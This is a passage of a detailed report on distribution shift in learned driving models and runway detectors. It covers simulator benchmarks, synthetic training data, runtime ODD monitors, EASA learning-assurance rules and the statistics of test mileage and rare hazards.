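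Testing a model on recorded driving hides the problem, because in every frame the car is where the human driver put it, whatever the model commanded. Researchers call this an *open-loop* test. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car as the model commands, and the model's next input comes from the new position.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) adds that a model may learn from features that accompany the right action without causing it. For instance, it might learn to brake when it detects orange cones instead of when something blocks the lane. It would then drive well until it met a blocked lane without cones.

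### Changing one thing on a simulated road

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested for this kind of mistake in CARLA, a simulator many researchers use for both training and testing. They built 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contained a standard CARLA situation similar to those in the models' training data. The other had the same road, traffic and destination but one targeted change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. They ran seven learned models in closed loop, three times each, and also a program with hand-written rules.

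| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
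| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (written rules) | Exact positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The last column gives the change as a share of the familiar score. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same test, defines it as 100 × (changed − familiar) ÷ familiar. SimLingo's success rate fell by about 24 percentage points from 79.3%, a relative drop of 30.6%. The average relative drop for the seven learned models was 22.8%.

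PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop, although it receives the true position of every object and uses no camera. Its errors must therefore come from what it learned. The track tests of braking at night could not separate such errors from sensor failures.

The results for the program with written rules show that the changed routes were drivable. The researchers had extended that program to cover the new situations, so its results don't show that written rules cope better with surprises.

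Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four models that did well on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. A measure combining the models' success rate and driving score fell by 54% on average when the situation required unfamiliar behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a fully blocked road. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 7% when the car only had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar.

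All four models scored about 100 on the familiar version of one test and zero when a wall stood across the road. Most of the walls carried a printed picture of a road, which would fool a camera, but TransFuser++ also had lidar and still did not react. When a few people were walking along the lane, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases. The text it produced about its driving often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

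The construction-site tests were the most revealing. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at a standard site and zero when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero when they removed the sign instead. Each model apparently changed lanes in response to one familiar object rather than the blocked lane. This is consistent with Koopman's explanation for Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes, but these are research models in a simulator, and nobody has shown that Waymo's software makes the same mistake.

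Changes in appearance alone did less harm. Three of the four models handled stop signs covered with stickers or snow as well as clean ones, which is the evidence against Cummings's example. The fourth, SimLingo, made stopping errors 33% of the time, up from 6%, mostly because it stopped too far from the line. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ detected deer and zebras, which have long legs, more reliably than pigs and crocodiles. When a car was parked at an odd angle, they still tended to report it as facing the usual direction, though TransFuser++ sometimes avoided it anyway.

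The paired routes may even understate the problem, because moving to other roads seems to have lowered TCP's score far more than the targeted changes did. TCP had a driving score of 59.9 on Bench2Drive, an older CARLA test, but only 24.7 on the familiar half of the new routes and 24.5 with the targeted changes. The new routes were not much harder to drive, since the written-rules program scored 97.0 on the older test and 95.6 on the new routes.

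### Recent models on rare German scenes

Wagner and colleagues tested driving models on 400 real scenes from KITScenes LongTail, without training the models on any of the dataset. Each model received camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and had to plan the next five seconds.

The researchers compared each plan with three reference paths and scored it from 0 to 10. A plan like the expert driver's gets 10, the right manoeuvre at a speed about 20% too high or low gets 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction gets 4. A plan that matches none of the reference paths gets 3.5, leaving the road gets 1, and crashing gets 0. Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points.

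| Model | Writes out its reasoning | Average score | Average distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.9 m |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.0 m |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 17.7 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.1 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.7 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.3 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.5 m |

Even Alpamayo 2 was far from driving like the expert. Five of the seven models had a median score of 3.5, the score given to a plan that matches nothing. These scores don't measure a drop in performance, because the test has no paired set of ordinary scenes.

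Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare situations. The table mostly supports this, though AutoVLA did worse than UniAD and DMAD. But the written reasoning can't explain the difference. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path, the model's score went from 5.06 to 5.10. When they made both Alpamayo models' reasoning increasingly random until it was nonsense, the plans became only moderately worse. Better training data or a better network could explain the higher scores, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

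The models' plans also often failed to match what they had written. A model might write that its lane was closing and that it would slow down and steer left, then plan to go straight on at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and acceleration in the text with those in the plan, for the first three seconds and the last two. Of the ten models they tested for this, the most consistent matched on all four comparisons in 50% of scenes and the least consistent in 3%. Alpamayo 2 matched on all four in 14% of scenes, though 56% of its individual actions matched.

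When a model's text and plan disagreed, the text was usually better. Using a simple model of how a car moves to turn the written actions into paths raised the scores of eight of the ten models. For AutoVLA, the written actions were better in 86% of disagreements, excluding ties. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, whose plans were better than their text.

This matters to an investigator who wants to use a car's written reasoning to find out what the car failed to consider. If the text mentions a closed lane, the model probably recognised the closure, but the text may still not explain why the car steered as it did. Wagner and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may also differ from its internal processing.

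### Alpamayo 1.5 in Northern Europe and India

Yoo and colleagues tested the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on two datasets, *Seeing Through Fog* from Northern Europe and METEOR from India, without further training on either. The model misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users, misinterpreted scenes and handled unpredictable traffic poorly. The researchers also tested SAM3, a general model that outlines objects in images, and it failed on some local emergency vehicles and on road surfaces in bad weather.

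The examples come without scores, and differences in camera setup could also be a cause, along with the weather and traffic. Teams use different cameras and mount them in different places, and Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes in sensor position significantly reduced performance. Driving the same car in fog and in clear weather would rule out differences in camera setup.

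### Why a model can be confident about something new

The driving model TransFuser++ once detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that models in unfamiliar situations usually defaulted to following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. A network would need some signal that a situation is outside its training data, and its ordinary confidence score is a poor indicator of this.

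A classifier usually computes a raw score *z* for each class it knows and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(class *i*) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The probabilities always add up to 1, even for an object that belongs to none of the classes. Suppose a strange object gets a score of 2 for pedestrian, −1 for vehicle and −1 for sign. The formula gives pedestrian a probability of 91%. If another object has the same features twice as strongly, and its scores are 4, −2 and −2, the probability rises to 99.5%. The model is more confident about the second object, even though that object may be further from anything in the training data. Training adjusts the scores only on the examples in that data, and nothing forces the model to be less confident about other objects. Many detectors have an extra class for background, but they may assign an unfamiliar object, such as a crocodile,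 to that class with high confidence.

Filos and colleagues proposed comparing several models. They trained a set of models on the same human driving and had each one score every possible plan by how likely a human expert would be to choose it. In familiar scenes the scores should agree, so a large spread is a warning. The cautious version of their method then picks the plan whose worst score is highest. In this invented example, scores closer to zero are better:

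| Plan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 |
| Drive straight on | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| Brake | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

Model A alone would swerve and model B alone would drive on, but the cautious rule brakes.

On nuScenes, the cautious version reduced the error at the end of the predicted path by about 9% compared with a single model of a similar kind, from 8.22 to 7.45 metres in Boston and from 8.91 to 8.09 metres in Singapore. The test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so they were probably not very different. Filos and colleagues also built CARNOVEL, a simulator test with new kinds of scene, and report that their methods beat all the alternatives there. They claim only that the method can detect and recover from some shifts away from the training data.

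Models trained on the same data can also share a gap and agree on a wrong plan. The four models tested at the wall all failed, despite having different designs and inputs. If all the models in a set had planned to follow the road in the picture, their agreement would have made the plan look safe.

Recognising fog is easier than noticing anything unfamiliar, but recent models are still unreliable at it. In an appendix, Yoo and colleagues asked three models that handle both images and text to name the weather in 800 frames from *Seeing Through Fog*. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised dense fog in 96% of daytime frames and 65% of night frames. It recognised light fog in 56% of daytime frames and 9% of night frames, and the other two models recognised light fog in 4% and 5% of night frames. Qwen3-VL-8B also gave the wrong weather for 79% of clear night frames. Some of its errors on clear frames came from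 calling the weather snowy when snow lay on the road, which is partly a matter of definition. Light fog may also be hard for anyone to see in a dark photograph. Still, a car that relied on such a model to detect when it had left its operational design domain would often get no warning.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of those frames but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million frames, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Engineers can smooth the alarms over several frames or raise the threshold, but a higher threshold misses more unfamiliar frames. Uber faced a similar choice when it delayed emergency braking because it feared false alarms.

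### Where broader training has helped

The general detectors did much better at night than the pedestrian-only ones, and may have learned from more varied images. Results from general-purpose language models also hint that varied training data helps. Wagner and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only the front camera image, the past path and the instruction. The models scored 4.18 and 4.05, above UniAD and DMAD, which were built for driving and received images from every camera. The leads are modest on a scale where an unmatched plan gets 3.5, and the newer language models differ from UniAD and DMAD in much more than their training data.

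SimLingo builds on a model that had already learned from images and text, but its success rate still fell more on the changed routes than that of any other model with a camera. Orion, which also contains a language model, had the smallest drop, but it started from only 52%. In existing models, slowing for something ahead seems to carry over to new situations much better than waiting at a blocked road does. Training on more varied images may therefore improve recognition more than behaviour.

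Developers can also get more out of the rare examples they already have. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so situations that make up 1% of the examples have little influence on it. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) changes the training method to give more weight to difficult, dangerous and complicated movements. It reports up to 28.8% less error than earlier methods in predicting paths on the hardest 1% of cases. An improvement that large on the same public datasets would mean that the scarcity of examples was not the only cause of the error.

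None of these comparisons holds the model fixed while adding data, so none can say how much of the improvement came from the data.

### From test scores to crashes

Wagner and colleagues compared their open-loop score with closed-loop driving scores from a simulator. The correlation was 0.59, so the open-loop score accounts for about 35% of the variation in the closed-loop scores. The usual measure, distance from the expert's path, had a correlation of −0.45 and accounts for about 20%. A developer who chose between two models by open-loop scores alone could easily pick the one that drives worse.

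In closed-loop simulators such as CARLA, the car's mistakes affect the rest of its drive, but CARLA's images look only partly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that a model has to be robust in simulation before anyone can expect it to be robust on real roads, but they do not claim that their results carry over directly.

SimLingo's 87% collision rate also applies only when people are walking in its lane. To estimate a crash rate from it, a company would need to know how often its cars encounter people walking in their lane, how fast the cars are going, and how often a supervising driver or a separate emergency brake would intervene.

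## Runway detectors learned from images

Finding a runway from the air is a narrower task than driving, because runways have standard markings and a landing aircraft sees them from a limited range of positions. Researchers can therefore state fairly precisely which images a training set should contain, and check whether it contains them. They have also trained the same network on different sets of images, which was not done in the comparisons of driving models.

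### From camera image to position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design based on one by the Swiss company Daedalean. First, a neural network finds the runway in an image from a camera in the aircraft's nose and draws a box around it. The second stage locates the runway's four corners and its edges inside the box. The third uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from where those features appear in the image. If the network draws the box around the wrong strip of tarmac, the later stages may calculate a precise position relative to that strip.

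Airliners can already land automatically. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) explains that airlines reserve automatic landings for bad weather because the equipment is expensive and these landings reduce the number of aircraft an airport can handle per hour. A camera system could help pilots in ordinary weather, and perhaps eventually land an airliner whose only pilot had fallen ill.

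Airbus demonstrated the idea in the ATTOL project and again in a later demonstrator called Dragonfly. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025) dates ATTOL to 2018–2020. Daedalean has studied a version for small aircraft with EASA and the FAA, but Ducoffe and colleagues note that the company disclosed neither its networks nor its training data.

These are still development projects. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on work that ended in September 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

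### How Ducoffe and colleagues made LARD

When Ducoffe and colleagues started, they knew of no public set of runway images taken from the front of an aircraft. They made most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the ground from satellite images. For each runway, a person marked the coordinates of the four corners once. A program then chose aircraft positions on the approach, Google Earth Studio rendered the view from each, and the program calculated where the corners would appear in the image.

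The positions came from an *approach cone*, a set of limits on six quantities. Three give the aircraft's location (its distance from the runway, its angle to the side of the centreline and its angle above the ground), and the other three give the direction it is pointing. At its far end, 5.6 km from the runway, the cone extends about 390 metres to either side of the centreline. The program drew positions mostly from the middle of each range, so fewer images show badly aligned approaches.

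The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all of them synthetic. The test set has about 2,200 synthetic images from 40 other airports and only 103 real ones, which the team took from landing videos on YouTube and labelled by hand. (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, count 1,800 real images in LARD, so it has presumably grown.)

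Ducoffe and colleagues limited the task to clear daylight, with the whole runway visible and the aircraft lined up with only one runway. They note that the dataset has few views in which the runway looks large, which could affect a detector close to landing. They also note that Google does not disclose how it processes the satellite images, so the images may share oddities that a network could learn.

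Other public datasets rely on simulation too. BARS and RLD come mainly from the flight simulator X-Plane, and RLD includes varied weather.

### Adding airports with several runways

Airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues, but the first version of the LARD dataset did not include them. Their March 2026 paper adds these airports and changes the approach cone because some of the old positions were unrealistic for a landing.

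| | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 150 m to 5.6 km from the aiming point on the runway | 280 m to 6 km from the start of the runway |
| Angle to the side of the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
| Airports | 16 for training, 40 for synthetic tests | 260, about half of them for training |
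| Image generators | 1 | 5 |
| Images | About 16,700 | About 110,000 |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight | Clear daylight |

The larger number of airports matters. In *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021), Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues trained networks on simulated approaches to Lisbon at two in the afternoon under a cloudless sky. They then tested changes in time of day, clouds, aircraft attitude and airport, one at a time. They concluded that the airport was the most important thing to vary.

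To choose the new airports, Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest in the world and dropped those with poor satellite images. Small airfields, where a pilot might have less equipment to fall back on, are mostly missing.

With parallel runways, the detector has to report the one the aircraft is lined up with. Bougacha and colleagues label a runway as inside the ODD if the aircraft is within that runway's approach cone. They label it "extended ODD" if the aircraft is outside the normal limits but within twice those limits.

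A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 57% of the runways in the extended group, while one trained on both groups found 95%. The second detector scored lower on the strict test, 0.63 against 0.70, because that test counts the extra detections as false alarms. Training slightly beyond the ODD gives a detector some margin when the aircraft drifts outside it, but a later stage has to select which of the reported runways to use.

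The team also trained 11 copies of another detector on images from different combinations of the five generators: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, Microsoft Flight Simulator and X-Plane. The copy trained on all five had the best average score. The copy trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all others.

All these scores come from synthetic test images. Pagetti and colleagues also show a detector running on a real video of a landing in Lanzarote, but it was a sunny day and they give no score.

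### Why real images of bad conditions are scarce

Labelled images of night landings are hard to get, even though the landings are routine and safe enough to record. Chigot and colleagues, most of whom work for Airbus, had access to a private set of images recorded at 27 US airports by an aircraft with cameras and sensors. Adding an airport requires another flight, and repeated landings at one airport produce nearly the same pictures. The labels come from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, so they can be wrong if the equipment is poorly calibrated or a cloud hides the runway.

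Snow and fog add a scheduling problem, because the aircraft has to be at the right airport when the weather arrives. Flying in poor conditions is also more dangerous, and regulation restricts it. The most useful training images might show a badly aligned approach in fog, which a responsible pilot would avoid.

A simulator can produce night images cheaply and label them exactly. Chigot and colleagues consider snow and fog more complicated than night, both to record and to simulate. Bougacha and colleagues kept to fair weather partly because some of their generators cannot show any other weather.

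### Training with simulated night images

Chigot and colleagues tested whether simulated images could make up for missing real ones. They used a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, that had already learned from ordinary photographs, and trained it in five ways:

- **Real only:** 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports.
- **Synthetic only:** 10,000 images from 199 airports, made with X-Plane 12.
- **Mixed:** both sets together, sampled at random.
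- **Balanced:** both sets, with equal numbers of real and synthetic images in each training step.
- **Aligned:** the balanced method plus a penalty, called CARE, that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways similarly.

They did this first with only daytime synthetic images, then with 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night images from the same airports. None of the training sets contained a real night image. The tests used 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight airports that were not in any training set.

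The score is *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100. It falls when the detector misses a runway, reports one that isn't there or draws the box inaccurately.

| Training | Day score, no night images in training | Day score, with synthetic night images | Night score, with synthetic night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 (same model) | 15.2 (same model) |
| Synthetic only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
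| Mixed | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Balanced | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Aligned | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The detector trained only on real daytime images scored 43 points lower at night. Adding synthetic night images to the training data raised the night score by 28 points. The network design and test images were the same, so a weak camera can't explain the gain. It must come from the training data, which is direct evidence of a data gap.

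This result doesn't quite prove that the night images made the difference, because the mixed set also had ten times as many synthetic images as real ones, from many more airports. Chigot and colleagues don't report how the detectors trained on daytime synthetic images did at night, a comparison that would separate these effects. By day, synthetic daytime images improved the score by less than seven points, so the extra images and airports probably explain only a small part of the improvement at night.

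Adding real daytime images to the synthetic set raised the night score only from 43.2 to 43.4. The differences among the three methods of combining the sets are also too small to mean much, since there were only 200 night images and the paper gives no margins of error.

Even the best detector scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. Simulated night images may differ too much from real ones, or runways may be harder to locate exactly in the dark. Training on real night images would help to tell which. The average precision doesn't measure how often the detector missed the runway completely, which would matter much more to a pilot than a slightly loose bounding box.

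### A monitor on a drone

A detector will be unreliable in some conditions even after better training, so another approach is to recognize when the aircraft has entered them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a runtime monitor for this purpose in October 2022, using a drone in place of an air taxi and a mock landing pad rather than a runway. The drone's detector looked for people on the pad, represented by mannequins.

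In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) set the detector's ODD from the available training data and their engineering judgement. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10° of vertical and a fixed area of the airfield. The monitor compared the drone's sensor readings with these limits. It also subtracted the height of the terrain from the drone's GPS altitude to get its height above the ground, which affects how large a person looks to the detector.

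A separate monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, contrast and number of edges. If either monitor found a problem, the system treated the detector's output as untrustworthy.

The drone made 12 flights, some of them deliberately outside the ODD, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. Torens and colleagues later labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand:

| Images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins found |
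|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD only | 96% | 87% |

These figures show that the limits separated good conditions from bad ones. The size of the difference depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the ODD, so it would not apply to normal operation. The monitor also didn't help the detector find anyone. When the drone was too high, the system could only warn the pilot to look for the people below. Inside the ODD, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins, and the monitor had nothing to flag because conditions were within the limits.

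For the last flight, the team covered the lens with three layers of clear tape to blur the image. The drone kept to the permitted height, speed and camera angle, so the ODD monitor could not have detected the tape. Brightness, saturation and contrast hardly changed. But the highest edge score with the tape on was 0.01, while the lowest without it was 0.1, so a simple threshold would separate the two. That is a good result, but it covers only one artificial fault, and the team had thought of measuring edges beforehand. An image of a landing pad with a bird's nest on it would probably pass all four checks.

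The monitor was not connected to the autopilot. In the planned design, a warning hands control to a human pilot just when conditions are worst. Tesla's monitor for degraded cameras relies on the same kind of handover, and NHTSA found that the results were poor.

### What EASA means by learning assurance

Aviation regulators normally approve software by checking how engineers developed it as well as how it performs. *Learning assurance* is EASA's adaptation of this to software that learns from data. Engineers often draw the traditional process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming back up the right. EASA and Daedalean added a second V in the middle for data and training, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

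1. Set the requirements for the learned component.
2. Collect, label and prepare separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the kinds of model to try and how to measure them.
4. Train the models and pick the best.
5. Evaluate that model on the test data, including where and how it fails.
6. Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check that it still performs as well after the conversion.
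8. Independently check that the team used the data correctly, and that the data are complete and representative.
9. Check the component against its original requirements.

Steps 2 and 8 are meant to find gaps in the data. Step 7 catches a separate problem, the accuracy a network can lose when engineers shrink it to fit smaller hardware.

Both depend on the operational design domain (ODD). EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from the ODD of the learned component, which can be narrower. DLR's drone was allowed to fly up to 100 metres, but its detector's ODD stopped at 50 metres. The definition that Torens and colleagues quote from EASA covers the distribution of each parameter as well as its range. A team that lists "day and night" therefore also has to say how much of each it expects, and a large enough shift towards night would take the component outside its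 ODD.

The ranges can also depend on each other. LARD 2.0, for example, allows the aircraft to roll by 30° when it is far from the runway but only by 10° when it is close.

Roughly, data are complete if they cover the whole ODD, and representative if they cover it in the right proportions. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) uses the example of LARD to show how to turn an ODD into dataset requirements.

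### Can anyone show that the data are complete?

Covering even the approach cone completely is difficult. Dividing each of its six quantities into only five bands gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, more than the 14,433 images in LARD's training set, and that count leaves out variations in airport, light and weather. A network can often work for positions between those in its training images, so a combination with no images is not necessarily a gap, but nobody knows in advance how fine the bands need to be.

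EASA commissioned a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods. The *MLEAP Final Report*, whose summary dates from May 2024, identifies more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. The project's consortium tested academic methods and commercial tools, and found none that could isolate even some of these factors. All the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need expert analysis, though the consortium still considers them useful for organising an assessment. These conclusions are the consortium's and not EASA's official position.

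One of the project's test cases was a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its network has to reproduce a table that lists the right response to each of a fixed set of inputs, so in principle engineers can check every entry. No such table exists for camera images. An ODD for runway detection specifies a few quantities, such as distance and time of day, but everything else in the picture can vary.

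All five image generators in the experiment showed approaches to the same airports, from essentially the same range of positions and in the same fair weather. Under the ODD's definitions, they covered much the same conditions, so an engineer checking the X-Plane images against the ODD could have judged the set complete. But a detector trained only on those images failed on images from the other four generators, because the generators differed in texture and rendering, which the ODD did not mention.

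Koopman and Widen's objection to the car industry's standard therefore also applies to runway detectors: a team can show at most that its data cover the conditions it has listed. None of the methods MLEAP tested removes this limit.

The practical response is to add safeguards beyond completeness. EASA limits where learned components may be used at first, and asks for monitoring of their inputs and, where risk remains, a separate layer of protection. Runways vary less than streets, so a team has a better chance of listing the conditions that matter. But Lindén and colleagues' finding about airports suggests that the surroundings still vary enough to cause problems.

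### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA has not yet turned learning assurance into binding rules. Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, sets out objectives for systems that assist or work with a human, and states that it is not definitive guidance. On 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025), EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA still referred to Issue 3 of the concept paper as "proposed".

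The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development. The committee's document list, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives mid-2027 as the scheduled date for the standard's supporting information.

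Until the rules are final, EASA can apply the concept paper's objectives to individual certification projects. A company that wants approval for a runway detector can start now, but it has to agree with the agency on what evidence is enough to show that its images are complete.

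## How much driving it takes to meet rare situations

A company that can't list every condition in advance can still discover some by driving. It can use fairly simple statistics to roughly estimate how far it would have to drive and how much danger would remain in the situations it had not yet met.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of failing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). The usual 95% limit is the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

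e^(−Fn) = 0.05

Fn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

**F ≈ 3/n**

After a million miles without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as three per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. They used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse than that, a company needs

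n = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ **275 million miles**

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could do this before releasing its cars to the public. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires fewer than 4 million clean miles for them.

Waymo has now driven about that far, but it had to put its cars into service to do so. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at more than 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. In October, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent, Alphabet, said that it had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

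This doesn't complete RAND's proof, because the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes but don't show whether anyone died. A version of the formula that allows for deaths raises the required distance to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would require recording about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace, though its fleet is growing.

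The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that any software update or change in the environment could invalidate the earlier miles. If Waymo changed its software once a month and counted only the miles driven since the last change, each version would have about 17 million miles. A month without deaths would then show only that the death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate.

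Restarting the count of miles after every software update is too strict, because most updates presumably leave most of the driving unchanged. But the count should still take updates into account, because an update can introduce faults that no number of miles on the previous version could have revealed. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

Koopman adds that the human death rate varies a lot with conditions, so a company can choose a flattering rate for comparison. RAND's figure covers all US roads and includes motorcycles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar concern about Waymo's data, which come only from urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

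### A thousand kinds of hazard or a hundred thousand

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the total failure rate, but not the number of different situations that contribute to it. According to Koopman's argument, that number determines whether more driving will help.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developer sees each about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the developer sees only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

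The same argument works with smaller invented numbers. Imagine two cities where a car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. One city has 1,000 kinds of hazard, each of which turns up once per 10 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once per billion miles. The total is the same:

1,000 ÷ 10 million = 100,000 ÷ 1 billion = 1 per 10,000 miles

If a kind of hazard turns up once every m miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in n miles is e^(−n/m). In a city with 1,000 kinds of hazard, each turning up once every 10 million miles on average, a car that drives 10 million miles has an e^(−1), or about 37%, chance of missing any given kind. About 368 kinds would remain unseen, and together they would produce a hazard about every 27,000 miles.

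| Miles driven | City with 1,000 kinds: unseen | Average distance to a new kind | City with 100,000 kinds: unseen | Average distance to a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 27,000 miles | 99% | 10,100 miles |
| 100 million | 0.005% | 220 million miles | 90% | 11,100 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically none | Practically never | 37% | 27,000 miles |

Now suppose the company perfectly fixes each kind of hazard as soon as the car first meets it. Only unseen kinds are still dangerous, so the distances in the table are also how far the repaired car drives between hazards it can't handle. Driving and fixing for 100 million miles makes the car extremely safe in the city with 1,000 kinds of hazard, but improves it by only about 10% in the city with 100,000.

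Real roads presumably have both common and rare hazards. If each of the two groups above supplied half of the hazards, the average distance between hazards would rise from 10,000 miles to 22,000 over the first 100 million miles of driving, but only to 24,000 over the next 100 million. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would greatly overestimate its later progress. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman calls this a ceiling and warns that it could make acceptable safety impossible to reach by a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

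Nobody knows which city real driving resembles more. In spring 2026 Waymo's fleet covered 10 million miles about every 18 days, so if its hazards were like those in the city with 1,000 kinds, it would have met nearly all of them within six months. Its new recalls in 2026 suggest that the tail is longer than that. This is weak evidence, though, because Waymo had only recently started offering rides on freeways, and some of the freeway failures were repeats that earlier fixes had not prevented.

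### Estimating what is still unseen

A developer can't look up the number of kinds of hazard, but the number of one-offs in its records provides a clue. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate of this sort while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If a developer has recorded N hazards, and N₁ kinds appear exactly once among them, the *Good-Turing estimate* is

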